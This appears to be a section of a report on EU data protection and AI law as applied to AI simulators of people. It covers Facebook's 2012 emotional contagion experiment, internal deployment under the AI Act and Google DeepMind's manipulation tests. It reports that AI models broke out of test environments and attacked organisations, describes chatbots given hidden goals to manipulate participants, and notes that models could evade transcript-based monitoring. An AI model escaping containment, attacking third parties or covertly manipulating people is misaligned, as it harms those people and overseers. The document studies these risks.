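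Most uses of a simulator are harder to bring under Article 22, because they determine what a company says to someone, not whether it will deal with them. An advertisement for shoes has no significant effect. European regulators' guidelines on profiling say that advertising usually falls outside the article, but that it could be covered when, for example, someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt.

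The lender's chatbot in the previous section fits that example, though it spreads its influence over many messages, none of which has a significant effect on the borrower by itself. An authority would have to persuade a court that the decision was either the whole conversation or the choice of whom to pressure. *SCHUFA* helps with that argument because the court interpreted "decision" broadly to prevent a gap in protection, but it did not settle whether influencing someone's choice counts as deciding about them.

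### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) first addresses whether the regulation applies to a model's weights, which are just numbers. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators judge each model separately, and the developer has to supply evidence.

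Some models cannot count as anonymous because they are designed to provide information about particular people. The EDPB gives the example of a model that imitates an individual's voice. A model fine-tuned to answer surveys as particular participants, like one in the Stanford study, would probably not count as anonymous either. A general simulator such as OSim-8B has a better chance, especially if its developers removed identifying details from the training data, but they would have to show that users cannot extract any that remain.

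Kogan's formula would probably be anonymous if it was like the weighted sum above. Each weight averages over all the participants who liked a page, so it reveals almost nothing about any one of them unless only one participant liked that page. The formula was also the part most useful for profiling new people. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not govern it, though a consultancy that applies it to a named voter is still profiling that voter.

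The EDPB's treatment of unlawful training data depends on the same test:

| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and its developer uses it | The unlawful training can make later use unlawful too |
| The model retains personal data and another company uses it | That company should have checked how the developer obtained the data |
| The model is truly anonymous | The unlawful training does not affect later use |

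In all three cases, regulators can still act against the original training. They can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the data. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole data set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. Retraining the model without the unlawful data may be enough. The EDPB therefore treats deletion of the model as one of the more drastic options, while the FTC made it a standard part of its Cambridge Analytica orders.

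Neither approach works well for models with open weights. A regulator could order a university to delete a simulator and tell known business users to stop using it, but it would have no practical way to find the thousands of copies on home computers.

### Forecasting groups without identifying anyone

A manipulator may not need personal data. A campaign can use a simulator to predict how women over 60 in rural areas will respond to a leaflet, describing them only with published statistics. The forecast uses no data about an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to it.

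| Use of the simulator | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| Forecast how a group described by published statistics will respond | No, if the model is anonymous |
| Print the best-scoring message on a poster | No |
| Paste in a customer's emails and predict the reply | Yes, even if the model is anonymous |
| Assign every person on a mailing list to a predicted type | Yes |
| Ask a social network to show the message to a type of user | Yes, because the network uses personal data to find them |

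The ICO found that AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that worked for the Vote Leave campaign, gave Facebook personal data from the campaign so that Facebook could find similar users, known as a lookalike audience. An advertiser may never learn who is in such an audience, but Facebook has to process its users' data to create it. The EU Court ruled in 2018 that the administrator of a Facebook page can share legal responsibility with Facebook even if it sees only anonymous statistics. By the same reasoning, an advertiser that specifies a lookalike audience may be responsible too.

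The GDPR does not cover posters, leaflets or newspaper advertisements unless someone uses personal data to direct them. This gap is serious because mass persuasion seems to need little personal data. Data protection law does more to protect individuals from fraud or pressure that exploits what someone knows about them. But it would do little to stop an outsider who runs an open model in secret, even though profiling named victims is illegal.

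Closing the gap by treating every group as a person would create other problems. A health department would need a legal basis to forecast how older people would understand a notice, although this restriction would give no individual more privacy. The better objection to a group forecast is that someone is using it to mislead people, which rules on manipulation should address.

### Meta and its users' conversations

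A company with a popular chatbot can collect personal information without an app like Kogan's, because users type their worries and plans directly into the chatbot. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and advertisements they see. Someone who discussed hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about topics such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation.

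In the EU, Meta would be the data controller, and every new use of the conversations would have to satisfy purpose limitation. If a woman asks the assistant to help her write to her landlord about overdue rent, Meta could use her message to answer her. It might also have grounds to use it to check whether the assistant gives accurate advice about tenancies, which is close to the reason she wrote. Training a simulator to predict how people in debt respond to loan offers is much further from that reason, and using her message to show her such offers is further still. Because the data is intimate and both uses could harm her, they would probably fail the compatibility test.

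A broad phrase in a privacy policy, such as "improving our services", would not be enough, because the GDPR requires a specified purpose. Meta would almost certainly need consent for personalised advertising. In the 2023 case, the EU Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect that it will use their data to personalise advertisements without their consent, so Meta's commercial interest did not outweigh their rights. The EU's Digital Markets Act separately requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data from different services.

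Meta's exclusion of sensitive topics would be hard to apply to conversations. The tenant might mention in the same message that she lost her job because of depression. If Meta could not separate the sensitive part when it collected the message, it would need an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent, for the whole message. She may also mention her sister's illness or her husband's politics, but she cannot consent for either relative, just as Kogan's participants could not consent for their friends.

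Training a general model is easier to justify than targeting advertisements. In May 2025 Meta began training its models on European adults' public posts and on their questions to its assistant. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offered a form for objections. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop the use of public posts. That ruling does not automatically cover a simulator trained on people's private conversations to sell them things.

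The GDPR has no general exemption for internal use, so these duties still apply if the developer keeps a simulator within the company. The GDPR is therefore a stronger control on the developer than guardrails or access rules, which the developer can lift for itself. But a regulator sees the training data only if it investigates, and users cannot tell from an advertisement whether a private message led to it.

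### Limits on targeted advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts profiling for advertisements more directly than the GDPR does. It bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, even if the user consents. It also bars advertisements based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. These rules cover social networks and marketplaces, which make their users' content public. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that answers one person at a time.

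The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter about online campaigns. A campaign can use personal data to target an advertisement only if the person concerned provided the data and gave explicit, separate consent to its use in political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling with special-category data. An online campaign that copied Cambridge Analytica would break all of these rules. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect, so lawful campaigns lost that channel too.

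Both laws are easier to apply when a company stores a label such as "conservative". A simulator can predict that someone will respond to an advertisement about immigration without producing such a label. It may have learned to recognise conservatives from the words they use or the hours they are online. The ban on special-category data also covers indirect inferences, so the lack of a label would not make this lawful. But to detect such inferences, a regulator would have to test whether people with different politics consistently receive different advertisements, and then rule out innocent explanations.

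### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon relax some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that simplifies the AI Act received final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

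The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two sides can begin to negotiate. Members of the Parliament have many amendments to resolve first. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy provisions. Until the institutions agree, the existing GDPR applies.

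The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the member states rejected this change. The narrower definition could have allowed a simulator's developer to use coded customer records if the developer did not hold the key linking the records to names.

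The proposal would also change the rules on purpose limitation and automated decisions. The GDPR already treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's broader definition of research could let companies use this rule for commercial AI development. It also criticised a plan to replace Article 22's prohibition on automated decisions with a weaker rule. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among the member states that appeared to drop both changes. However, the member states' October position includes a definition of scientific research based on general principles, along with some exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).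 How a court interprets those principles could determine whether a company's simulator counts as research.

The largest change for developers would be a new article on AI. Rudl reports that companies could train models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and that people would have a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would presume such an interest for almost anything done "in the context of AI", including the reuse of decades-old chats and social media posts. noyb campaigns against the change and presents the strongest version of the case against it. The member states describe the text as a clarification with safeguards, but noyb points out that the rights and duties the text mentions already exist.

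If noyb is right, a company could train a simulator on its users' old messages without asking them, and would have to stop using a person's data only if that person successfully objected. The separate limits on political advertising and on profiling with special-category data would still restrict how the company used the simulator to target advertisements, but they would not restrict using it to choose a single message for everyone.

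## A developer's own use: Facebook's 2012 experiment and the reach of the AI Act

Anyone who wants to misuse another company's simulator first has to get access to it. A company that owns a social network already has its users' data, a way to reach them and the staff to build a model, so it doesn't need anyone's permission. Such a company can also experiment on its users without a simulator. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw from their friends, then measured how their own posts changed.

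### What Facebook changed

The experiment tested whether people catch emotions from what they read. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, designed it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. Their 2014 paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, explains that Facebook already used an algorithm to choose which posts to show in a user's News Feed, because people's friends wrote more than anyone could read. The experiment added another filter. A program labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words.

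In one half of the experiment, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. In the other half, the same applied to negative posts. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and the filter did not affect private messages.

Leaving out posts also makes a feed shorter, which could itself affect people, so each half of the experiment had a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained a positive word, losing 10% of the positive posts was comparable to losing 4.68% of all posts.

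| Posts removed | Change in share of positive words users wrote | Change in share of negative words | Total words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 pp | +0.04 pp | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 pp | −0.07 pp | 99.7% |

The effects were tiny. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is roughly one positive word fewer for every five people. The researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so it is also uncertain whether anyone's mood changed. Kramer and colleagues argue that users were not simply copying their friends, since removing negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But people might have changed what they posted out of tact, for example by putting off sharing holiday photographs when their friends seemed to be having a bad week.

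The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, which would matter to a company that earns money from users' activity. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### Why no ethics board reviewed it

Unlike the Stanford interviews, Facebook's experiment was not reviewed beforehand by a university ethics board, although it involved about 650 times as many people. Kramer and colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that every user gave informed consent by accepting the policy when opening an account. But a person who accepted the policy in 2009 could not have learned from it that an experiment would take place in 2012, and could not have declined to take part.

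In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, explains how the experiment avoided review. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside the university's programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". The Common Rule, the US government's rules on human research, usually calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but it did not bind Facebook because Facebook was a private company. The journal's policy required adherence to the Common Rule, but its editors considered the paper appropriate to publish on the information they had. After a public outcry, Verma expressed concern that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

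All of these decisions depended on who had run the experiment. If the two Cornell researchers had recruited the same people themselves, they would have needed approval from their university's review board. Aleksandr Kogan, who supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, could collect Facebook data only while Facebook let his app do so. Facebook faced no equivalent check when it ran the experiment itself.

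A platform with a large audience also needs a simulator less than an outsider does. An experimenter needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the size of the main one here. Testing a hundred versions of a feed would take about 4 million people. That would be impossible for most propagandists, but Facebook had 1.23 billion users at the end of 2013, according to *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, an article by journal editors about the controversy, so the tests would have used about 0.3% of them.

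A simulator would still appeal to such a company because it is faster and draws less attention. No user sees the versions the company rejects, so nobody can complain about them. Most of the testing would also involve no human participants, so it would not normally trigger review by an ethics board.

### Does the AI Act cover a company's own use?

Suppose that Meta, Facebook's owner, trains a simulator on its users' posts to predict how much people would write with each of a thousand versions of the feed. Meta then shows the winning version to users in Europe, but nobody outside Meta uses the simulator. This is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model inside the organisation.

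A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's AI Act has no such sentence. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers internal use anyway. The author works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and treats the question as open while finding the arguments for coverage stronger. They rest on Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act applies to and offers four routes:

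| Route in Article 2(1) | How it could reach Meta's simulator | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A provider puts a system into service | Meta makes the simulator available to its own staff | It is unclear what counts as use "in the Union" |
| A provider places a system on the market | Meta's staff use it in the course of business | This stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| A deployer is in the EU | Staff in Dublin use it | A team in California is not covered |
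| A system's output is used in the EU | Its predictions determine what Europeans see | It is unclear when a finding stops being an output |

The first route is the most straightforward because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that supplying something means making it available, which a company can do for its own employees. Someone defending Meta could argue that "supply" implies a second party and that product law normally covers goods that leave the factory, but that reading would leave the words "for own use" with almost no purpose.

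The second route depends on reading "commercial activity" as anything done in a business context. EU guidance on product rules supports that reading, and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo still doubts it, because this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

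The fourth route matters most if Meta keeps the simulator in California. If the simulator chooses the order of posts for a user in Dublin, its output is clearly used in the EU. But suppose the Californian team learns from the simulator that people write more when they see more birthday posts, and an engineer writes a rule that moves those posts up the feed. Meta could say that Europeans are seeing the result of an engineer's judgement. An authority could reply that predictions are outputs under the Act, and that Meta used one to design its European feed. The reply seems right for a rule taken directly from a prediction, but less so for a general lesson that engineers absorb over several years.

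### The exception for purely internal processes

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A model becomes part of an AI system when a developer adds components such as a user interface. Article 2(1) applies to providers that put *systems* into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duties for a model it never offers to anyone else. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

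Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits this argument. It says that a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that without this rule, the Act could cover a company's internal use of a narrow, weak model while exempting its most capable general model.

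The recital then makes an exception. A developer's duties for its own model do not apply if it uses the model for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that people's rights are not affected. Both conditions have to hold:

- Meta uses a simulator to guess how journalists will receive a press release. The exception probably applies.
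- Meta uses it to choose the order of posts in the feed. The exception does not apply, because the feed is the service.
- Meta uses it to find out which of its employees would accept a smaller pay rise. No outside customer is involved, but the employees' rights may be affected, so the exception probably does not apply.

The recital also says that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models with a potentially large effect on society. On its face, that would prevent a leading AI company from using the exception for its most powerful model. A small specialised simulator may not be a general-purpose model, in which case only the rules for systems matter.

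A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. This recital also concerns only the duties attached to models, so a simulator inside a working system could fall under Article 5's ban on manipulation even if the model's developer owed no duties under the rules for models.

### When research is exempt

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, that a developer has built and put into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A simulator that a university laboratory builds only to study how people form beliefs fits this description well. A company could claim the same exemption for a simulator built by its research department.

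The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest a narrow exemption, and under another recital, other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. Pistillo also finds that the recitals distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research, which loses its protection once the resulting system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines both. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work like scaling up production. These definitions suggest that AI research could be classified by its scale and its purpose.

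Pistillo raises objections to both tests. Some pure science is enormous, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, where a single paper can have around 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to establish, because a finding published today may help to train a commercial model next year. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in the GDPR that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company could argue that it should have the same meaning in the AI Act.

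Facebook's experiment would probably fail both tests. It produced a paper in a scientific journal, but it ran on hundreds of thousands of users of a live product. The researchers also described it as one of the tests Facebook runs to improve the feed, so science was not its sole purpose, even if the science was genuine.

A simulator that really does begin as science is a more difficult case. Suppose Meta's researchers build one to study emotional contagion and publish the results, and a year later the product team asks them which feed would keep people posting. Meta could point out that the exemption covers both a research system and its output. The better answer is that advising the product team is a second purpose, so the exemption no longer applies. But an outside authority would have trouble finding out that the researchers had sent results to the product team.

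Meta might build a research-only simulator from a general-purpose model that it also uses in its chatbot. As Pistillo notes, Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", which could mean that the simulator is exempt while the model inside it is not.

### Tests on simulated people and tests on real ones

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Unlike the science exemption in Article 2(6), which applies to systems used for research, it applies to the work of producing a system and covers commercial work. Pistillo finds it unclear how much of the development process the exclusion covers, from early experiments through training to later fine-tuning.

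A developer might try to stay under this exclusion permanently by calling its simulator an unfinished prototype. The counterargument is that the exclusion ends when a company first uses a system for its intended purpose, whatever the company calls it. On that reading, the simulator is in service if the product team consults it every Monday before changing the feed.

The exclusion in the EU AI Act's *Article 2* does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines the subject of such a test as a natural person who takes part in it. A simulated user is not a natural person, so a company can run a million of them through a misleading feed and stay within the exclusion. The exclusion stops applying when the company shows the feed to real users, even if it tests only a thousand of them for a day.

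| Step in a repeat of the experiment | Would the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Train the simulator on users' old posts | Probably not, since this is development |
| Try out feeds on simulated users to study emotion | No, if the simulator exists only for science |
| Regularly try out feeds on simulated users to improve the product | Probably, because the simulator is in service |
| Show the best feed to 1,000 Europeans as a trial | Yes |
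| Show it to every user in Europe | Yes |

This is a sensible place to draw a line, because simulated people cannot be hurt. But it means the Act may not apply while a developer is learning how to manipulate people. With a simulator, the developer can easily do almost all of the search for the most effective feed before any real user sees anything.

If the Act did apply, it might not forbid the experiment. Article 5 bans manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and an effect of one fewer positive word for every five people is unlikely to qualify. The Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary news feed is not on the high-risk list. Data protection law would be the larger obstacle in Europe, because accepting a platform's terms of service is not valid consent to an experiment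 those terms do not describe.

### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute over these boundaries is about hacking rather than manipulation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Euronews reported in October.

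According to Constantin, the requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

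Lawyers object that the incidents happened during tests, which the Act excludes. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The limit on real-world testing might help the AI Office, because an agent that breaks into Hugging Face, a real company, is no longer operating in a simulation. OpenAI could answer that "testing in real-world conditions" covers only tests planned for the real world, and that this one was supposed to stay in a closed environment. That is the more natural reading of the words, but it would let a developer keep its exemption because its containment had failed.

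The AI Office could also rely on the duties for models with systemic risk. Pistillo notes that providers have to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The companies could reply that this duty applies only to models the Act already covers, and that it doesn't yet cover a model still in testing. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on how closely the tested models were related to ones already on sale.

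By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January, and that a company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The outcome would matter for simulators because the same exclusion protects them. A developer could, for example, train a chatbot to persuade simulated customers and, through a configuration error, connect it to real ones for a weekend. If that accident ended the exclusion, the developer would have a legal reason to isolate such tests properly. Otherwise, the developer might be subject only to other laws, such as data protection and consumer law.

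### Independent review for simulations

Some researchers want to regulate simulations of people without first deciding whether the simulations count as research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses models of a particular person's mind that an organisation updates as it gathers more data. In one example, a mental health clinic builds a model of a patient called Diego from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. His care team tries out messages on the model before speaking to him. The model might help the therapist avoid shaming Diego, but an insurer could use it to predict whether he will stop his treatment.

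The clinic can call this treatment planning instead of research, and a platform that simulates its users' reactions can call it product optimisation, so they may not need an ethics board. Bonagiri and colleagues propose treating such work as "human-subjects-adjacent" and requiring independent review in proportion to the risk. Reviewers would examine where the data came from, what people had consented to, how the organisation planned to act on the results and how someone else could misuse them.

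Such a review would also consider the people a user might later try to influence, whom the Stanford rules do little to protect. Bonagiri and colleagues also argue that the ability to influence someone should be enough to trigger oversight, however accurate the model is. An accurate model of what frightens a person is more dangerous when used by someone who wants to frighten them, though regulators often treat accuracy as a virtue.

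The proposal's main difficulty is getting a company to submit to review. Cornell had a competent ethics board in 2012, and it decided the experiment was outside its remit. Bonagiri and colleagues do not say which body could demand a review from Meta or stop a project that failed one. A board that Meta appointed and paid could help a conscientious manager, but Meta could overrule it.

Another problem is that a large platform constantly tests changes to its product, and a board could not read a proposal for every new button. Matching the level of review to the risk would help, but the company would usually be the one judging the risk. A law could reduce this discretion by requiring review whenever a company uses predicted emotions or beliefs to choose what a large number of people see. That rule would have covered a simulated version of Facebook's experiment but not most button tests. It would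 also cover a health service choosing its clearest leaflet, so review would have to be quick in simple cases.

### Preconditions for governments

Governments can also simulate the people they govern. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a model of a country's immigrants. One government could use it to find out which support would help them into work, and another to plan deportations around their likely reactions. The paper sets three conditions for letting such simulations influence policy:

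- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The modellers should check them against what those communities report about their own lives, because official records may reflect past discrimination.
- The people being simulated should take part. They should help to choose the scenarios and the measures of success before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest the results.
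- Someone should be accountable. The public record should show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and whoever commissioned it should not control its validation.

A health ministry that simulates responses to a vaccine leaflet might measure success by how many people say they will get vaccinated. Residents might insist on also measuring how many understand the side effects. A leaflet that hid the side effects could score best on the first measure but would do badly on the second. Involving residents could therefore shift the simulation from optimising the leaflet back towards checking it.

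Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and validated each simulation and how people have used it. They think voluntary rules could work because governments are adopting simulations slowly and few groups build them for policymakers. That is plausible for university teams advising a city council, but less so for the companies that already sell simulated audiences to marketing departments. Luo and colleagues criticise these companies for keeping their methods secret.

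The conditions help keep an honest government from being misled by a bad simulation, but they do less to stop a dishonest government from using a good one. Validation makes the forecasts more accurate, which also helps a manipulator. Migrants who corrected a model's errors about how families respond to raids could improve it for the ministry that plans the raids. They would have good reason to refuse unless they could also prevent that use, which a right to contest the results would not let them do.

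## Google DeepMind's tests and threshold for harmful manipulation

Laws and ethics boards often don't cover a developer's internal work, but several large AI companies have written their own rules. Under these rules, a company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and promises extra safeguards for models that exceed a capability threshold. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set such a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

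### The threshold and its safeguards

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and the April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts" during interactions with it, and the likely result is "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

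The framework does not quantify "substantially" or "severe". A chatbot that talked thousands of patients out of cancer treatment would presumably meet the threshold, but one that moved a million voters by 1 percentage point might not, because nobody could say how much harm had followed. The April edition added a lower tier of thresholds for significant harm that falls short of severe, but this tier covers only weapons of mass destruction and risks from AI research and misaligned models, not manipulation.

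For a model that reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends protecting the weights at "Security Level 2+". This level is based on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The company does not recommend stricter security because it expects manipulation to cause harm slowly and society to have some defences against it.

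Google DeepMind also has to develop safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. These may include refusal training, monitoring and identity checks on users. Its staff then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether to accept the case.

These release rules could restrain outsiders and licensed users, but they restrain Google much less. The company requires a review of misuse safeguards only for external deployment, so it can keep developing a model that has passed the manipulation threshold and let its own staff use it. Google DeepMind does review high-risk internal uses under its AI research thresholds, but it has no matching rule for an advertising team that uses a highly manipulative model to write Google's own advertisements. The company monitors the risk that an employee will misuse a model, but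 considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now.

### What Google DeepMind has tested

When the threshold was new, Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger of harmful manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A Google DeepMind representative replied that the company was tracking models' ability to manipulate people and had developed new tests, including some with human participants.

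Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives early results from a study of 610 people in the UK. Some participants talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read cards with common arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the earlier alert level.

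A study of this size would probably miss a modest increase from one model to the next. The chatbot condition had 421 participants. If each model had talked to that many people and about 30% of them had signed a petition, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points, and a much lower chance of detecting one of 3 points.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, more than it gives to cybersecurity. Those pages cover threat models, an assessment against the threshold and external testing. The report evaluates safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, but not for manipulation.

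### Nine experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method in detail and apply it to Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might be judging a proposed policy, dividing money between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them to one of three conditions:

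- Under explicit steering, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Under non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.
- In the control condition, participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

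The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was £3 in the UK. The charities and funds were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
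| Existing belief became stronger | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | The non-explicitly steered chatbot did worse than the cards |
| Belief moved to the other side | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the other two conditions |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
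| Gave up or staked bonus money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

A statistically significant result shows that the conversations had an effect beyond that of the cards, but the effect could still be small. Such a result doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, because the researchers counted every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. They suggest that the chatbot may have done well in finance partly because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. In health, Gemini's safety training may have made it a duller conversation partner, and the cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive.

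Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy questions even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A company that tested its model only on Americans could therefore badly misjudge the model's effect elsewhere, and predictions from a simulator trained mostly on American answers could be wrong for the same reason.

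### Why counting manipulative tactics is not enough

The researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If each reply were independent of the others, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one tactic with probability

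1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% under explicit steering, and

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37% under non-explicit steering.

The two chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy or got them to act, even though one used the tactics more than three times as often as the other.

One explanation is that some tactics backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned another group or made them doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so the chatbot may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The non-explicitly steered chatbot could also use ordinary arguments, and in the British political experiments the chatbots that made the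 most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive.

A test based only on transcripts can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably better at changing minds, so its transcripts alone would have made it look more dangerous. A model that makes few crude appeals could look safe and still be very effective. If a developer trained its model to avoid the tactics such a test detects, the model might stop using clumsy tactics but keep using effective ones.

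Transcripts are still worth reading. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their judgement. Checking transcripts before release also costs a developer far less than recruiting 10,000 people. But a lack of manipulation in the transcripts is weak evidence that a model cannot change what people believe.

### What these tests miss in a simulator

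A simulator can help influence people without ever talking to them. Suppose a company uses a simulator to choose an ordinary chatbot's replies, as the lender did. A tester would find that the chatbot alone is an average persuader and that the simulator alone produces only numbers, which contain no appeals to fear and persuade nobody. The danger comes from combining the two, which is essentially what Hackenburg and colleagues did.

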